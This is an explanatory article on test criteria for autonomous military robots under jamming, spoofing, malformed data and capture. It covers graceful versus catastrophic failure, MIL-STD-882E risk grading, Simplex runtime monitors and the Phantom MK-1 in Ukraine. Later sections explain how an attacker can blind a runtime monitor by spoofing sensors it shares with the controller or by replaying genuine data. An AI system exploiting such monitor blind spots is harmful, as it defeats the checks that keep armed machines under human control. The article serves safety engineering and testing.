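# Graceful and catastrophic failure as a test criterion for autonomous robots under attack

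## Testing a robot that is expected to fail

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person steering each movement. Armies use these robots to carry supplies, fetch the wounded, watch ground and, in some cases, shoot. Before issuing a robot to troops, they usually test whether it can do its job, such as reaching a building, delivering a load or spotting an intruder. This measure works well enough on a quiet range but badly in a contested environment, where an adversary actively interferes with a robot's signals, software or body. A capable enemy will make some robots fail there whatever their makers do, so testers need to know what a robot does when it fails.

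A robot under attack might sit down, lock its weapon and erase its radio keys, or it might keep moving at full speed or fire at whoever is in front of it. Engineers call a failure graceful if the robot loses function in an orderly, bounded way, and catastrophic if the failure kills people or does other severe, irreversible harm. A mission success score doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose two robots each attempt 100 patrols under jamming and finish 90, so both score 90 per cent. The first sits down in all ten of its failed patrols, while the second sits down in nine and fires a burst into a parked ambulance in the tenth.

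Reliability figures have another weakness under attack. A buyer can plan for a bearing that wears out at some average rate. But an enemy who finds a trick that works on one robot can soon try it on every robot with the same software, so a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on the test range may succeed far less often in the field.

Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported a Ukrainian assault by ground robots alone, which Russian drones defeated. A mission score would record only a failed attack. A commander would also want to know whether the guns on the stranded machines could still fire, and whether Russian troops could recover working radios from them. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, described ground robots in RUSI's *'Robots don't bleed'* as regularly saving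 soldiers' lives in evacuation, resupply and mine clearance, and as "increasingly, fighting". They also operate for longer without human control. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, relayed a manufacturer's claim that software had driven its vehicles on a front-line route lasting 17 hours, which would expose them to jamming for a long time.

### An invented patrol robot

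A hypothetical patrol robot with four legs and a gun helps to keep the problem concrete. Its figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. It weighs 60 kg and walks at up to 3 metres per second, a jogging pace. It holds the cryptographic keys it needs to use its unit's radio network, and an operator can stop it with a button on a handset.

At top speed the robot's kinetic energy is ½ × 60 × 3², or 270 joules, about what it would gain by falling 46 centimetres. That is enough to knock an adult down, and every second of delay before braking adds 3 metres to the distance it covers. The gun creates the risk of unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Anyone who captures the keys may gain access to the whole network, not just one robot. The stop button may not prevent these harms, because it works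 by radio and an attacker could jam the signal.

### Three kinds of interference

Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies that a receiver uses, so that it can't pick up the real signal. The patrol robot has two receivers worth jamming: the control radio, which receives the operator's orders, and the satellite navigation receiver, which supplies the robot's position. Once the control radio is jammed, the stop button does nothing. Remote stops generally have this defect because they depend on a channel that an enemy has good reason to attack.

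Spoofing, or sending false signals, belongs with jamming because both use radio, but it is harder to notice. The attacker transmits an imitation of a genuine signal, such as a navigation signal that places the robot 200 metres east of its true position. A robot can detect the loss of a signal when it is jammed, but it may follow a false one down the wrong street without raising an alarm.

Jamming also gives designers a reason to remove the human from the loop. *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a *Time* magazine report reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), described Ukrainian quadcopters that can attack Russian soldiers without a human in the loop when communications fail. A drone that loses its radio link may therefore end up on the ground or carry out an attack that no person approved at that moment. Engineers decide which will happen long before the jamming starts, and this is much of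 the reason for specifying and testing how a robot fails.

The next kind of interference is hostile or malformed data, which arrives through channels that still work. Malformed data breaks the expected format, such as a message too long for its field, a missing value, or a speed reading of minus 4,000. Badly written software may crash on it, or freeze with the last motor command still in force. Hostile data can be well formed but chosen to mislead. A pattern on a wall may cause an image classifier to report a person where there is none, or the robot may accept a forged order as real. *Time* raised the worst case, in which an enemy hijacks a fleet of robots through software back doors and turns it on its owners.

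Physical interdiction means physically stopping, seizing, blocking, toppling or opening a robot. It requires no electronics; a ditch, a net or a hard shove may be enough. Legged robots are easier to knock over than tracked ones, and if a toppled robot's software keeps commanding a walking gait, its legs thrash near anyone who approaches. Capture can also expose secrets. *Time* compared captured drones to flying smartphones that store or transmit detailed intelligence, and the patrol robot, with its keys, would be more valuable to a captor.

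An attacker can combine different kinds of interference. He can jam the radio so that the operator sees nothing, topple the robot, and then open it without hurry. A robot could pass a separate test for each kind of interference and still fail badly in that sequence, for example if it erases its keys only when the operator sends the order.

### Why learned software is hard to predict

A learning-enabled robot relies on models trained from data for its perception, movement or decisions. In ordinary control software, an engineer writes the rules, such as halting when an obstacle comes within two metres, and a tester can read each rule and check the robot's behaviour around its limits. A trained model's behaviour comes instead from a training program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, often millions, until the model's outputs match the wanted ones on the training examples. This process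 determines how the model behaves near those examples but does little to constrain it elsewhere. Given an input unlike any of them, such as smoke with a flare behind it, the model still produces an answer, sometimes with a high confidence score, because its arithmetic produces an output for any input.

Hand-written software can also behave unexpectedly, and trained walking controllers often cope with rough ground better than hand-written ones. But it is hard for a tester to generalise from the tests that the robot has passed. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that black-box components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

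Testers cannot try every combination of conditions, and the enemy needs to find only one that they missed. If ten conditions might matter to the patrol robot, such as light, rain, slope and radio noise, and each has five levels, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. At ten minutes each, one robot would need around 186 years to go through them once. Simulation takes far less time, and the department recommends using it extensively, but a simulator contains only the physics and sensor faults that its builders put in.

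The department also observes that when no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. It complains that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. Its recommended methods include adversarial testing and what it calls failure path testing, so official guidance already supports studying failures deliberately.

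### Developmental, operational and live-fire testing

Developmental testing takes place during design, while faults are still cheap to fix. In the United States, the manufacturer runs the early trials, and government test teams working with the programme office run further ones. An office under the Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering issues guidance for these trials, including the 2025 guidebook. For the patrol robot, a developmental test might mean cutting the radio fifty times while it walks on a fenced range, and reading the logs after each run. The engineers control the conditions, so they can repeat a failure until they understand it.

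Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use the system under realistic conditions, against a realistic opponent. The people who run the tests must be independent of the programme that developed the system. Each service has its own organisation for this: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. Above them, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, oversees the larger programmes and reports to Congress. In an operational test, the patrol robot would face an opposing team that had its own jammers and chose its own tactics, which would make the test more realistic but harder to repeat.

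In American law, live-fire testing covers both firing realistic munitions at a system to find out how well it survives and firing a weapon at realistic targets to find out what damage it does. The term does not cover a robot simply shooting at targets on a range. The services carry out these tests, and the same Director oversees them. The legal duty to test survivability applies mainly to major systems with features that protect their users in combat, so it probably would not cover a 60 kg machine with nobody aboard. It is still worth finding out whether the gun can fire after a bullet goes through the robot's main computer.

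Armed robots undergo additional review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Testing also continues after the army accepts delivery. Because a software update can change how a robot fails, the Department of Defense counts testing during operations and maintenance as part of the same testing process.

### The Phantom MK-1 in Ukraine

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, builds the Phantom MK-1, a humanoid robot for military work. It weighs about 80 kg and walks at 1.7 metres per second. According to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*, it uses a large language model, the type of software behind chatbots, to turn instructions into movement. *Time* reported in March 2026 that two of the robots had gone to Ukraine in February, initially to support front-line reconnaissance. Later accounts emphasised carrying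 loads, and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, which follows a report by the American broadcaster CNBC, described mainly logistical tasks in dangerous areas.

Reports conflict on whether the two Phantoms were armed in Ukraine. Ukranews' *Ukraine receives Phantom MK-1 humanoid robots for testing at front* said in its headline that they would not hold weapons yet. In June the company's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said in the BBC's *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield?* that the pilot with the US military covered handling weapons and not firing them, but that weaponisation was part of the testing in Ukraine. A month later he told Euronews that he expected to begin testing weaponised versions "as early as next year", according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. The Next Web stated that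 no humanoid had fired a weapon in a conflict. Most likely, the two Phantoms were unarmed and Pathak's June comments were about plans.

The MK-1's reported limits were ordinary ones. It could carry only about 20 kg, was not waterproof and lacked the battery life for large-scale use. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) added that robots in the field need stronger joints and the ability to get up after a fall. An enemy can collect a robot that cannot get up. During *Time*'s visit to the company's headquarters, a Phantom crashed to the floor more than once. Militarnyi and *Time* also discussed capture and false signals as risks for such machines, but neither gave results from testing a Phantom against them.

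In November the trial came into doubt. *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026), published by Focal News, a small San Francisco outlet, cited Craig Smith, a journalist who had accompanied the team and said that they never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation, confirmed to the outlet that no demonstrations took place. Mike LeBlanc, the company's co-founder, who had described to *Time* what he learned from taking Phantom to Ukraine, wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo". This is hard to reconcile with the BBC's statement in June that the Ukrainian military was then testing two units. Without a test record from an independent body, the findings are best read as the company's own account of its robot's weaknesses, believable mostly because it is unflattering.

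The company has also run short of money. Tech Times UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Soldier Startup Misses Payroll* (2026), drawing on CNBC, reports that it missed payroll on 30 October and that employees were still unpaid two weeks later. The company had advertised $24 million in Pentagon work, which CNBC linked to contracts associated with Boardwalk Robotics, a firm the company bought in late 2024. Focal News found four contracts in Boardwalk's name, worth a total of $3.22 million. Violante's *Foundation Future Industries, stipendi saltati e CEO sotto accusa* (2026) reports that Pathak dismissed LeBlanc and four other employees on 25 November, and that LeBlanc sued for wrongful dismissal on 3 December.

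The company nevertheless presented a successor in November, the Phantom MK2, which is protected against rain and dust and can carry up to 91 kg. It plans early production for the start of 2027. The company maintains that a human will keep the final decision on the use of force, and it has not ruled out building armed versions if the US military asks for them.

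## What makes a failure graceful or catastrophic

Graceful degradation means that a robot loses functions in bounded, predictable steps, starting with the dangerous ones. Suppose the patrol robot's control radio goes dead. After two seconds the robot cancels its firing permission, the software and hardware state that lets the gun fire without fresh human input. After five seconds it slows from 3 metres per second to 1, and after thirty it sits down and stays there. Each step is bounded because it has a deadline and limits what the robot can still do. The steps are predictable if a tester can predict the robot's state from how long the radio has been dead.

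Engineers can easily overlook the order in which a robot loses its functions. In ordinary computing, graceful degradation often means only that a service gets worse gradually instead of stopping, as when a video call drops to a blurred picture. A robot that lost its camera, then its map, then the use of its legs would fit that description, even though it could still fire its gun and could no longer recognise anyone.

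In its guidebook, the US Department of Defense tells testers to check for graceful degradation during failure path testing, but the glossary does not define the term. The department also expects graceful degradation from runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex controller during operation and hands control to a simpler one when limits are near. The guidebook treats "robustness and resilience" as a single outcome that covers both software that recovers and carries on and software that fails safely, so a contractor could deliver either one and claim to have met the requirement.

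### Six neighbouring terms

Robustness is the ability to keep working normally despite interference. If satellite signals are jammed, a robust patrol robot still finishes its route because it can navigate by camera. This is valuable, but a tester can't infer from it what the robot will do when someone fills the street with smoke.

Fault tolerance is the ability to keep a function going after a part breaks, usually because a spare takes over. If one of the patrol robot's two forward cameras fails, the other covers the same view. Spares work well against random breakdowns but less well against an enemy, who can look for something that defeats a part and its spare at once, such as smoke that blinds both cameras.

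Resilience is the ability to recover. A resilient robot might sit down when it loses its position, work out where it is once the jamming stops, and resume its patrol four minutes later.

A fail-safe robot fails into a condition that doesn't endanger people, for example by locking its gun and folding its legs when it loses power. A fail-secure robot protects its secrets and refuses access, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the case. These aims can conflict. In a power cut, a fail-safe door unlocks so that people can get out, while a fail-secure door stays locked. A patrol robot that has erased its keys may be unable to verify a shutdown order from its own unit, so it should lock its gun before erasing the keys.

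A function is fail-operational if it must continue for a stated time after a stated fault because stopping would be worse. For example, a stretcher robot whose main computer crashes might keep walking to the aid station on a second computer. Designers often meet this requirement with fault tolerance. The same robot could have fail-operational legs and a fail-safe gun, so it makes little sense to apply either term to a whole machine.

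### Severity and probability in MIL-STD-882E

American military programmes grade harm with the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. It covers mishaps, which are events that unintentionally kill or injure people, make them ill through their work, damage or destroy property, or harm the environment. It has four severity categories, and a hazard belongs in a category if it could produce any one of the results listed there.

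| Severity | People | Financial loss | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Irreversible significant impact |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | Reversible significant impact |
| Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one work day | $100,000 to under $1 million | Reversible moderate impact |
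| Negligible | Injury or illness costing no work days | Under $100,000 | Minimal impact |

Severity depends on the harm a hazard could cause, regardless of the actual outcome. If the patrol robot fires into an ambulance that turns out to be empty, the hazard is still Catastrophic because the same burst could have killed someone.

The table suits an armed robot under attack fairly well but needs two additions. Any unintended use of force should count as a catastrophic failure, regardless of how close the shots came to hitting anyone. The table should also cover stolen secrets. If an enemy takes working keys from the patrol robot, the standard's categories cover only the financial loss and any deaths that result, though the damage to the network may be severe and irreversible.

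The standard has five probability levels for hazards that still exist. The next table combines these levels with severity, using the standard's risk matrix. The numbers are examples from a non-mandatory appendix, and a programme that uses its own numbers must document them.

| Probability | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
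| Probable | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A Catastrophic hazard carries at least Medium risk, however rare it becomes, unless the programme eliminates it. Elimination is a sixth probability level, for hazards that can no longer occur, and the Department of Defense does not accept training, warnings or protective equipment as ways to reach it. A programme could eliminate the hazard of unintended fire from the patrol robot by removing its gun, but not by telling soldiers to stand clear.

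The army can still use a robot with a High rating, but an official with the right authority must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the users must also formally concur. How much risk a pass criterion should allow is a separate decision.

Every probability also needs a denominator, such as missile firings, miles driven or years of service, and the choice can change the risk level. Suppose the patrol robot keeps driving at speed in 3 of every 100 patrols under jamming, and that this could kill someone. The probability per jammed patrol is 0.03, which is Probable, so the risk is High. If the enemy jams only one patrol in fifty, and the robot never fails this way otherwise, the probability per patrol is 0.0006. That is Remote, so the risk drops to Serious even though the robot is the same. An enemy who notices the weakness can jam every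 patrol and push the risk back up to High. Grading hazards per attack is therefore safer than grading them per patrol.

For software, the standard requires programmes to consider how bad the result of a failure could be and how much control the software has over the hardware. It doesn't rely on severity and probability alone, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine, in the department's words, and can't be based on historical data. The requirements are strictest for software that controls dangerous hardware when nothing else has a chance to step in safely. If the result could be Catastrophic, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. If it doesn't finish this work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High.

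This approach makes sense for hand-written programs but is harder to apply to a robot that uses machine learning, because an engineer can read all the code that runs a trained model and still not know when the model will misclassify a stretcher party as an assault team.

The current version is the 2012 edition with Change 1, which the Pentagon issued on 27 September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists amendments that mainly concern civilian harm and leave the severity categories, probability levels and matrix unchanged. They define civilian harm to include damage to civilian objects as well as casualties, and add its mitigation to the examples of requirements that a programme must identify. The plan behind the change had called for safety reviews to consider features such as aborting a weapon after launch or rendering it safe,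 which are forms of controlled failure. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited Change 1 in a safety supplement dated 1 May. A new edition may follow, since DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard.

### Slopes, cliffs and harm

A robot's failure can be measured on two separate scales, how fast performance falls as interference grows and how much harm the failure does. A tester can plot the first as a line that slopes or drops sharply. A robot's place on one scale doesn't determine its place on the other, though people often confuse the two when they call a failure graceful because performance declines gently, or catastrophic because it collapses.

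A patrol robot might complete every route until the jamming reaches a certain strength, then immediately sit down with its gun locked. Its performance drops from 100 per cent to zero, and nobody is hurt. A commander may dislike the suddenness, but the failure is graceful in the sense that matters for safety.

Another robot might never stop, but recognise people a little less well as smoke thickens. In clear air it mistakes one person in 1,000 for an armed enemy, and in the thickest smoke one in 100. Its accuracy falls gradually from 99.9 per cent to 99 per cent, which looks almost flat on a graph. On a street where the robot meets 200 people a day, though, its mistakes increase from one every five days to two every day, and each could kill someone if the gun is live.

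A failure can also be gradual and harmless, or sudden and disastrous. A robot might walk more slowly as it becomes less certain of its position. Or its software might freeze with the last motor command still in effect, so that the robot walks into a crowd at 3 metres per second.

The US Department of Defense recommends boundary searches, in which software looks through simulated conditions for places where a model's output changes rapidly. This is a good way to find abrupt changes, many of which are dangerous. But a search for abrupt changes alone would flag the robot that sits down and might miss the one that slowly loses the ability to tell civilians from soldiers. Testers also have to measure harm at every level of interference, not just where the output changes abruptly.

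### Three robots under jamming

Three invented robots, A, B and C, show the effect of reducing test results to one number. Each makes 100 patrols under the same jamming. When a robot fails, it either sits down or keeps running at speed until it hits something or its battery dies. The weighted average in the last row scores a completed patrol as 1, sitting down as 0.5 and running on as 0.

| Result of 100 jammed runs | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
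|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Sat down | 30 | 27 | 100 |
| Ran on at speed | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Success rate | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Weighted average | 0.85 | 0.835 | 0.50 |

A and B have the same success rate, and C is worthless by that measure. The harm count is the number of runs in which a robot kept going at speed. B has the worst count, with three, while A and C are equal. Neither measure is enough by itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that act on learned models, notes that a high average success rate can conceal rare but severe failures, and that "indiscriminate refusal precludes useful execution". Robot C refused indiscriminately, and an enemy could keep it out of a battle with one cheap jammer.

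The weighted average gives full credit for success and half credit for graceful failure, so a robot can make up for catastrophic failures by succeeding more often. Robot B scores (70 × 1 + 27 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) ÷ 100, or 0.835. Its three runaways put it only 0.015 below A, a gap that a reader could attribute to chance. If B completed four more patrols and sat down in four fewer, it would score 0.855 and beat A, even with the same three runaways.

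A tester might respond by penalising runaways. If each one subtracts *w* points, B's score becomes (83.5 − 3*w*) ÷ 100. At a penalty of 10 points B scores 0.535 and still beats C, and it falls behind only when *w* exceeds about 11.2. To set *w*, the tester has to decide how many completed patrols make up for a robot running into people. A reader who sees only the final score can't see that decision, or tell whether a robot earned the score through caution or through speed and luck.

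Counting each type of failure separately is better. The US Department of Defense suggests measuring major failures, minor failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions as separate metrics, and plotting them over time. For B, such a report would show three losses of control in 100 jammed runs, whatever else the robot achieved.

The standard's matrix gives a similar result. A robot that knocks someone onto a kerb could kill them, so a cautious analyst would classify Robot B's runaways as Catastrophic, though another might argue for Critical. At a rate of 3 in 100, the risk is High under either classification, even if all three runaways happened on an empty range and hit a fence. Robot A's clean record is encouraging, but 100 runs are too few to rule out runaways.

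### Hard cases

Sitting down counts as harmless in the three-robot example, but it can be dangerous elsewhere, most plainly on a road. Suppose the patrol robot loses its radio while crossing a supply route at night. It locks its gun, slows and sits down in the lane, as designed, and a lorry swerves to avoid it and rolls over. The steps were bounded and predictable, but their order was wrong for a road, where standing still is dangerous. A robot that ignores foreseeable traffic hasn't degraded gracefully.

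Safety engineers call the least dangerous stable state available in the circumstances a minimum-risk condition. Suppose a robot loses its signal while crossing a road, 4 metres from the verge. Moving for four more seconds at 1 metre per second would get it off the road. But if the enemy is also sending false navigation signals, those four seconds might take it further into the traffic. The right choice depends on which of its sensors are still reliable, so "stop on loss of signal" is an incomplete requirement.

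When an empty stretcher robot loses its sense of balance, cutting power to the legs may be the safest response. With a wounded soldier on board, the same action could drop him 80 centimetres. If he weighs 80 kg, he lands with about 630 joules, more than twice the energy of the patrol robot at top speed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no response is safe in every situation, and that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load. The stretcher robot therefore needs to be fail-operational, but only enough to hold its load until it has lowered it.

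The drop is hard to grade because its severity depends on the casualty's condition. A broken leg that heals would be Marginal, since Critical requires permanent partial disability or at least three people who may need hospital treatment. But a man who is already bleeding could die from the fall, which makes the hazard Catastrophic. He could also die if the robot gently lowers him in a field and waits there for two hours. A tester who records that run as a graceful failure has considered the robot's behaviour but not what happens to the patient. For this mission, the definition of graceful failure has to limit how long the robot may hold a casualty before someone reaches him.

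In the last case, a sentry robot can spot a person at 100 metres when it starts its watch. Dust settles on the lens, the jamming slows its link to a second camera, and by morning it can see only 40 metres. It has lost function gradually and its gun has stayed locked, but its operator still believes the ground is covered, and an attacker walks through the gap. If the robot had suddenly gone blind at midnight, somebody would probably have noticed and sent a soldier.

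In this case the decline did damage because it was too gradual for the operator to notice. Predictable steps are of little use to an operator who can't tell which step the robot has reached, so graceful degradation should require the robot to report each loss. The Department of Defense's description of semi-autonomous software partly covers this, because it includes fault detection that alerts whoever is in control that safety action is needed. Reporting is harder in a contested environment, where the jammer that weakens the robot may also block its report. The usual remedy is to have the robot send a short signal every few seconds while it is healthy, and to treat silence as a failure. This detects a lost link but not a dirty lens, so the robot also has to measure how far it can see and stop sending the signal when that distance is too short.

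## How a robot reaches a safe stop

After a robot detects a fault, it must reach and hold a safe state, a condition in which the remaining risk of harm is acceptable. The software that was steering the robot may be the part that failed, so designers usually leave the stop to a separate and much simpler program called the fallback controller.

### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

Many designs of this kind follow the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance with four parts: a complex controller, a monitor, a switching rule and a fallback controller. On the patrol robot, the complex controller would be the learned software that picks the route and moves the legs. The monitor reads the sensors, perhaps fifty times a second, and works out the robot's position and speed and what is in front of it. The switching rule compares these results with fixed limits. The complex controller's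 commands go to the motors until the robot gets close to a limit. The switch then disconnects the complex controller and connects the fallback controller, which slows the robot, folds its legs and keeps it on the ground.

Engineers first proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating control software while a machine was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It suits trained models because no one has to prove them safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than making it fully verifiable. The fallback may be only a few hundred lines of code, so a tester has a good chance of checking it fully.

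Engineers disagree about how much checking the fallback needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes one school that requires extensive verification of the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic. Another school has the machine keep calculating a safe way out as it moves, so that it can switch to the latest one at any time, rather than assuming that the fallback is sound. The patrol robot would then take a step only after working out how to stop from its new position. This requires less trust in the fallback, but it needs a fast computer and an accurate model of the ground.

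### Working out when to switch

Each machine needs its own switching rule, partly because stopping distances differ. Suppose the patrol robot is moving at 3 metres per second when a person appears in its path. The monitor and switch take 0.4 seconds to react, and the legs then slow the robot by 3 metres per second every second.

- Distance covered while reacting: 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 metres
- Distance covered while braking: 3² ÷ (2 × 3) = 1.5 metres
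- Total: 2.7 metres, in 1.4 seconds

If the rule acts only when a stationary person is 2 metres away, the robot will still be moving at about 2 metres per second when it hits them, even if every part works as designed. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.2 metres in the 1.4 seconds it takes to stop, so the switch would have to act when they are about 5 metres away.

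The stopping distance also changes with speed and ground. At half speed, the robot needs just under 1 metre, a little over a third of what it needs at full speed. On mud that halves its braking, it needs 4.2 metres from full speed. If smoke cuts its view to 2 metres, it has to stay below about 2.4 metres per second to stop within the distance it can see. A speed limit that engineers set on a dry, clear range may therefore be wrong in the field, and a good monitor lowers the limit as the view shortens or the footing gets worse.

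### Runtime assurance on the test range

In its 2025 guidebook, the US Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance mainly as a way to test safely. The guidebook describes a "wrapper" that surrounds the software under test and has the authority to guide the robot to a fail-safe condition. The wrapper is deterministic, meaning it always responds the same way to the same inputs. With a wrapper in place, testers can try an unproven controller in harder situations, recover the vehicle when something goes wrong, and start again. They can also reuse the wrapper with any algorithm that fits its interface. The department expects the wrapper to provide some protection from adversaries as well, because it can check commands and counter corrupted code.

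A wrapper makes a test harder to score. If the army issues the robot without it, soldiers will have to deal with every failure it caught in testing. If the wrapper goes into service, testers have to test it as rigorously as the rest of the software. In both cases they should record each intervention, because a robot that needed 40 interventions to finish 100 patrols has a poor controller.

The department acknowledges that runtime assurance makes the system more complicated, uses computing power and adds software to verify. It calls defining a safety boundary with many dimensions, and checking it in real time, "a significant challenge". The stopping-distance example used only speed, distance and grip, but a real boundary for a legged robot also involves the angle and speed of every joint. The guidebook also allows machine learning in the anomaly detector, which would bring back some of the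 unpredictability the wrapper is meant to contain.

Elsewhere the guidebook goes too far, with the statement that runtime assurance allows exploration "without the risk of catastrophic failures". It can make such failures rarer. A monitored robot causes a catastrophe when a hazard arises and either the monitor misses it or the fallback fails to deal with it. Let *h* be the probability that the complex controller does something dangerous during a patrol, *m* the probability that the monitor misses it or notices too late, and *f* the probability that the fallback fails after taking over. The probability of a catastrophe is then:

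*h* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *f*]

If *h* is 0.01, *m* is 0.02 and *f* is 0.05, the result is 0.00069, or about 7 in 10,000 patrols. A perfect monitor would reduce this only to 5 in 10,000, because the fallback would still fail one time in twenty.

An attacker can raise both *h* and *m*. If an attack makes dangerous behaviour certain but doesn't affect the monitor, *h* rises to 1 and about one attacked patrol in fourteen ends in catastrophe. If the attack also prevents the monitor from detecting that behaviour, *m* rises to 1 as well, and catastrophe is certain.

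### When the monitor and the controller share a sensor

Suppose the patrol robot must stay out of a market, and a false navigation signal makes it appear to be 200 metres east of its true position. The complex controller steers by the false position and heads for the market. The monitor checks the same false position against its map, detects no problem and leaves the fallback off. The controller and the monitor are separate programs, and both have worked as designed.

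*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of mobile phone networks, argues that an attacker who controls a monitor's inputs can stop it from detecting a hazard at all, rather than just making it slightly less reliable. The strongest earlier guarantee it cites calculates a limit on the risk of failure from the monitor's measured delay and its rates of false alarms and missed detections, but these measurements describe random errors. The argument also applies to robots, since their monitors depend on measurements too. *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a review of machines that combine software with physical processes, finds that the Simplex design protects mainly against a compromised controller or firmware and doesn't address sensor spoofing or timing faults.

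The obvious remedy is to give the monitor different sensors. The patrol robot could estimate its position by counting steps and measuring turns, which no radio signal can falsify. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours this kind of diversity over identical spares, because copies of a learned component tend to share its faults. But separate sensors can have hidden connections, such as a shared clock, power supply, processor or calibration, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns. Step counting also becomes less accurate the further the robot walks. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that a safety case for a Simplex design must cover all such connections, and show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the machine safe.

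The robot needs a rule for what to do when two sensors disagree. If it averaged the false satellite position with a correct step count, it would place itself 100 metres from its true position. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends restricting what a robot may do when its sensors disagree. For the patrol robot, this could mean slowing down, cancelling its permission to fire and, if the disagreement lasts, sitting down. An attacker could exploit this caution to halt the robot, but that is far less dangerous than letting it walk into a market able to fire its gun.

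Checks on a single sensor give weaker protection. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a study of flight control under false sensor data, notes that alarms triggered by unusual statistics fail against a replay attack, in which the attacker plays back genuine data from earlier in the sensor's operation. Some earlier designs avoided the problem by assuming that an attacker could not compromise certain sensors. On a battlefield, someone would have to justify that assumption for each sensor.

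Shared inputs can also carry a software attack from one controller to the other. If a malformed message crashes the complex controller, the fallback may crash on the same message a moment later. The 2025 review describes a design in which the fallback receives each input after a short delay, so the system can detect the first crash before the fallback reads the message that caused it. The delay slightly increases the stopping distance.

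### Why cutting the power can make things worse

Stopping a factory robot arm is fairly simple. The arm is bolted to the floor, and if an emergency stop cuts its power, brakes clamp the joints and hold it safely in place without electricity or working software. A walking robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so without power it falls on whatever is beneath it. If the 80 kg Phantom fell, it would be a serious danger to anyone standing next to it.

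The European standard EN 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories of stop:

- Category 0 removes power at once.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine slows down, and removes it after the machine has stopped.
- Category 2 also slows the machine under power, but leaves the power on afterwards.

*Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, describes a safety controller that the company once added outside Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. Digit would fall if communication with the controller failed, so the controller created a new hazard. The company later put a safety computer on board and added a Category 1 stop, which also works when communication is lost. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes the same feature. A Category 1 stop helps a legged robot only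 if it ends in a posture the body can hold without power. Even with these changes, Agility kept its deployed Digits behind physical barriers.

An outside safety controller on a military robot would let an enemy topple the robot with a jammer.

### The fail-passive gap

Engineers call a machine fail-passive if it becomes safe when it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to industrial safety certification when a robot lacks this property. The Siemens team built a work cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres around a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. The robot walked between two stations along a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who steps through, covered the open side. When someone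 interrupted the beams or pressed the emergency button, a safety computer sent the robot a wireless stop command. The robot was then supposed to halt and remain standing, and a person had to reset the system before it could move again.

The authors divided the delay between detection and standstill into stages.

| Stage | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 |
| Safety computer's input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
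| Safety computer completes a cycle | 15–40 |
| Wireless order reaches the robot | 30–39, with a limit of 192 |
| Robot's onboard software receives the order | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 |

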